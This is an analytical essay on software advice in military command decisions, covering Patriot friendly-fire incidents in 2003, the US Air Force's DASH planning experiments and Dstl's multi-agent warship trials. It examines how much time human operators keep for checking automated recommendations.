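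The soldiers controlling those systems were reportedly miles away. At that distance an operator needs little protection from riflemen, but still needs cover from artillery and long-range drones. The operator also needn't belong to the platoon the robot supports, so the platoon could keep its soldiers for other tasks. The American plan puts operators closer to the fight, at least in its first stage. Ukraine's fairly static front probably makes it easier to operate from a distance, because operators can prepare shelters and radio relays in advance. An armoured unit on the move would have to keep setting them up again.

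Breaking Defense doesn't say how many people each Ukrainian mission needed, and a mission "without infantry" may still need many soldiers. One person may drive the robot while another flies a drone to show the way ahead. Others may have to load, charge and repair the robot, and bring back a wounded passenger from wherever it stops. If those people belong to a separate drone unit, they won't be counted in the infantry's numbers.

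Hill (2026), in *Nato must figure out how to command and exploit UAS teams*, reports that Martin Carr, the founder of AVR, holds up Ukraine's use of drones as a model for NATO's own combat teams. A NATO army hoping to follow that model could learn a good deal from a single Ukrainian unit's duty roster, if it listed everyone who worked on a robot's mission and how many hours each person spent on it.

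## Machine advice in command decisions under time pressure

Reports from soldiers, drones and robots go to a command post, where a staff turns them into decisions for a commander. Software can speed up most of that work, but some parts much more than others.

### How a command post decides

Suppose a drone spots an enemy missile launcher under trees beside a road. The staff gathers the drone's video, an intercepted radio message and a patrol's report of engine noise. It draws up options, such as an air strike, artillery fire, or watching to see where the launcher goes, and compares them for speed, risk and danger to anyone living nearby. The commander chooses one. Before the order goes out, somebody checks that the target is a launcher, that it is still there, and that no friendly troops have moved close to it.

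Software can help at every step. It can merge three reports of one vehicle, list combinations of aircraft and weapons, and rank them. It can also partly check a target by comparing its position with a map of hospitals and friendly units. But the map will be wrong if a patrol has moved since its last report, and someone has to call the patrol to find out.

The minutes in this table are invented.

| Step | By hand | Software forms options | Software also gathers and compares | Same, with a shorter check |
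|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather reports | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Form options | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compare | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Choose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **21** | **12** | **5** |
| **Check's share of the total** | **20%** | **38%** | **67%** | **20%** |

Once software does the first three steps, the check takes two thirds of the total time. Even software that worked instantly would save only three more minutes, so a commander who wants to go much faster has to shorten the check.

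An officer with eight minutes to decide can call the patrol, get a fresh picture from the drone and ask the air controllers who is flying nearby. If there is only one minute, the officer can do little more than reread the screen, which will not make an error in the data look any less convincing.

Suppose 3% of the software's plans are wrong, and a long check catches 80% of those while a short check catches 20%. With the long check, each decision takes 12 minutes, so the staff makes five an hour and lets a wrong plan through about once every 33 hours. With the short check, each decision takes five minutes, so the staff makes 12 an hour and lets a wrong plan through about every three and a half hours.

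Delay is risky too, because the launcher may fire or drive away. But faster software can leave more time for checking. If the launcher will stay put for 40 minutes, a staff that chooses a plan in four minutes instead of 32 has 36 minutes left to check it instead of eight. Much depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check the plan or to act sooner, though they may have to act immediately if a missile is incoming.

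### A Tornado over Kuwait

The US Army's Patriot air defence system finds objects by radar and classifies them by computer. According to MIT Technology Review, the console displays the computer's conclusions as icons. Patriot also sends coded requests that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley is an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years.

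During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged 11 targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the Patriots destroyed both, killing three aircrew.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry into the first loss. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, appeared. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF request, got no answer and fired.

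The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. He may have counted from a later point, but neither account explains the difference.

The crew checked the symbol against IFF, but this added little because Patriot's software already treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. They needed an independent source, such as a wider picture of air traffic. However, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

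Waiting would probably have worked, because the software would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been right, the system's operators could have been killed while they waited.

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors. The table groups its findings by where the fault lay.

| Fault | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Design | The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, so they were broad enough to include a descending Tornado. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit did not warn of some such failures. |
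| Training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones, and had little practice at spotting false alarms. |
| Procedure | The rules for self-defence did too little to protect friendly aircraft. The battery was working without direct links to its headquarters and lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF. Planners had routed aircraft without allowing for Patriot positions, and pilots had misleading instructions about flying without IFF. |

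US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. It attributed the mistake to the Tornado's IFF failure and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it also found fault with the rules. Fixing only the transponder would have left aircraft with different faults exposed to the other weaknesses.

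### The second look that failed

After a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado jet, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, according to Hawley. Patriot then could not fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile's own radar seeker found no ballistic missile, and the missile homed in on the F/A-18 instead. In Hawley's account, the officer either did not know what the order would do in that mode or forgot under pressure.

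Central Command's published summary differs from Hawley's account. According to the summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. Each one's report made the others more confident. Hawley's explanation is more detailed, but it is one expert's account, published 13 years later.

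Both accounts suggest that adding people to a decision does not always add a real check. If two crews watch similar radars and use the same classification software, they can easily make the same mistake, so a second crew's report is worth much less than a call to the air controllers. Hawley also describes a design fault in which one order could mean "prepare" or "fire" depending on a setting that its sender could overlook.

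### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, or more than 4,000 for every missile.

When friendly aircraft far outnumber real threats, a high proportion of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false. If each sortie counts as one chance to shoot down a friendly aircraft, Patriot avoided doing so 99.995% of the time. Yet it shot down friendly aircraft in two of its 11 engagements, or 18%. The first percentage is rough, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. The second matters more to a crew looking at a hostile symbol, although it leaves out false symbols that crews saw and did not fire at.

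The board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight intercepts confirmed and a ninth probable. It thought the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not skies full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators more control.

More control slows the decision to fire, however. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a crew often cannot get permission before a ballistic missile arrives. The restriction was never tested, because no more missiles came.

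Better training takes no time during an engagement. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that crew training did not cover this. He also quotes an Army board's criticism of the "rote drills" in that training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing called some operators' skills at following aircraft "atrophied" after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles.

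The same briefing urged the Army to avoid "autonomous fire units". Government Executive read this as advice to operate Patriot manually. But the British inquiry used "autonomous" for a battery working without its headquarters, and the Army may well have meant the same thing. Switching such a battery to manual operation would still leave its crew without the wider air picture.

The Army changed Patriot's software and began teaching crews to question its classifications. In a 2006 test of the new software, Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly-fire incidents far too often, and many of the same human errors as before. In 2017 he wrote that the content of training had improved but that training was not much longer.

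Friendly fire extends beyond old equipment and Patriot. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was sailing with.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

Patriot crews had to judge one conclusion from the system at a time. Newer software offers command posts lists of plans, and the US Air Force has tested such software since 2025 in experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In two-week events in Las Vegas, software teams build tools for currently serving air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in a simulated fight.

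Most of the published results come from official releases. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first experiment, and *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) covers the next. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) reports on DASH 3.

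| | DASH 1, April 2025 | DASH 2, July 2025 | DASH 3, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software teams | 4 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military | 6 from industry, 1 military |
| Task | Work out which actions are possible, allowed and desirable | Match a weapon to a target | Build complete courses of action |
| Speed | Decision time fell seven-fold | Under 10 seconds per recommendation | Under 1 minute, against about 19 for people |
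| Number of options | 3 times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | No comparison in the release |
| Quality | Errors on a par with people's | Accuracy on a par with people's | Best tool 97% valid, people 48% |

In DASH 1, battle managers completed one scenario unaided and then a similar one with software tools. Decision time dropped seven-fold in the aided run. Because that run always came second, practice could account for part of the improvement, though probably not all of it.

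In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Checking one company's solutions at a minute each would take more than 100 hours. An operator would look at only the top few, so ranking good plans first matters far more than producing many. The department reports that in one case 70% of recommendations were valid, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%.

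The DASH 3 result is the most striking, but it compares the best tool with typical human performance. The release includes no figures for the other tools or for the best people. The Air Force judged the plans itself, and the releases don't state whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and pressed people to solve them within an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. But the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so part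 of that 97% is due to human preparation.

Ohlund did not consider any of the tools ready for operational use. The task was also one of 13 steps the Air Force counts in producing an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps with 97% accuracy on each, and errors were independent, 67% of plans would be free of mistakes. Later steps might catch earlier errors or make them worse.

One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The one-minute figure is the time taken to produce such a plan, and the releases don't give the time people needed to find and fix its flaws.

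In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that airmen and members of the Space Force tested the software's reasoning while its developers sat behind them. A captain said that one assignment had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that they could now finish five or six in that time. By then the team had also had a week's practice. The Air Force was still analysing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared in July, but Ohlund said the early trends again showed much faster decisions.

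The latest DASH used harder problems, with changing rules of engagement and no perfect answers. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or quality. It would be useful to know whether the tools kept their advantage on these problems, because a plan's validity is much harder to score when experienced officers could reasonably disagree about it.

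### Several software agents on one warship

A ship's crew may get conflicting advice from several programs at once. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, studied this in Intelligent Ship, a three-phase project that had ended by 2024. In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke describe how companies built software agents for separate jobs, including navigation, engines and power, damage control, and assigning weapons to threats. Dstl then connected the agents in a simulated warship, where Dstl's military advisers served as the operators.

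Suppose the navigation agent recommends turning left to avoid a collision, while the weapons agent recommends turning right to give a laser a clear line of sight. The power agent reports that the ship can't run the laser and its motors at full power together. Each agent may be correct about its own job, but the ship can take only one course of action.

The project passed such conflicts to another agent, an "arbitrator", which ranked the options. An early version learned by trial and error, and the project later considered fixed rules, optimisation and probabilistic methods. Tate and Cooke wanted the choice of method to depend on how fast the decision must be, how complex it is and how well the software must explain it. They also proposed layers of arbitrators, in which one would resolve conflicts between navigation agents and a higher one would weigh the result against other factors, such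 as the power available.

Arbitration between agents spares the crew from settling every disagreement, but a single ranked list may hide disagreements that would warn the operator to look more closely. Tate and Cooke want displays that let operators examine the reasons behind a recommendation, which would help if operators had time to do so.

In the trials, operators could not always tell whether an agent was still calculating or had failed to find an option. A crew with a minute to decide needs to know whether an answer is coming, and the uncertainty affected operators' trust and situational awareness.

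Mansor's *Human-machine teaming for Artificial Chief Engineer* describes trials of Rolls-Royce's agent for engines and power in three modes. The agent could act and inform the operator, act unless the operator vetoed the plan in time, or wait for approval. Experienced naval staff found the display clear and useful when the agent acted and then informed them. When they had to veto or approve its plans, the designers had added buttons to the display but not the information staff needed to use them well, and staff found it hard to interpret quickly.

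Too few people took part for statistical analysis, and Mansor points out that officers trained on today's ships may judge such software differently from future crews. The wider project used no realistic data and did not measure whether people working with agents made better decisions than people alone. It is more useful as a list of design problems than as evidence that teams of people and agents work.

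### The dispute over targeting speed

Mansor's result is close to an argument made at a hearing on military AI held by the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses were concerned both about weapons that choose their own targets and about software that can shape the decisions leading to a strike while a person remains formally responsible for the last one.

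Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

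Pentagon policy calls for both speed and human judgement. Its 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its work around the technology, and an earlier strategy set a goal of fast "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A 2023 directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. That requirement applies to weapons, but a program that only recommends targets may influence a strike without being one.

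Air Force officials respond in the DASH releases that people still make the final decisions and that software leaves them more capacity to do so. Henley quotes Elizabeth Frost, who leads the Air Force Research Laboratory's work on DASH, as saying that a well-designed team can free up an operator's mental resources. Officials also argue that a force slower to decide than its enemy will lose. People in a hurry make plenty of mistakes without software, as the 48% figure from DASH 3 suggests, so a slower human process is not automatically safer.

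That last point is a good one, but it also makes it less reassuring that a human makes the final decision. If people under pressure produce valid plans only about half the time, they may not be much better at spotting an invalid one. Checking a plan is often easier than making it, but it takes some of the same knowledge. An airman who has never worked with electronic warfare would struggle to notice that a jamming plan won't work. Software that compares the plan with the briefing could help, since Ohlund found that people forgot much of what they had read. People could then concentrate on what the briefing leaves out.

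The Patriot inquiries support Mysyshyn's general argument, because those crews had authority to hold fire but little independent information. They are not evidence of how any current targeting system performs. Oliverio's article links the debate to a deadly strike on a school in Iran, but the strike alone does not establish that AI selected the target, or that an officer approved a bad recommendation without checking it. To settle those questions, investigators would need to establish what the screen displayed, what else the people in charge could find out, and how long they had, as the RAF board did for the Tornado.

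The Air Force could answer part of the general question without waiting for an accident. Its releases report how quickly software produces plans, but not how many bad plans operators catch. The organisers of the next DASH could plant invalid plans among the software's recommendations, give operators one minute to check some recommendations and eight minutes to check others, and publish how many invalid plans the operators caught under each time limit.
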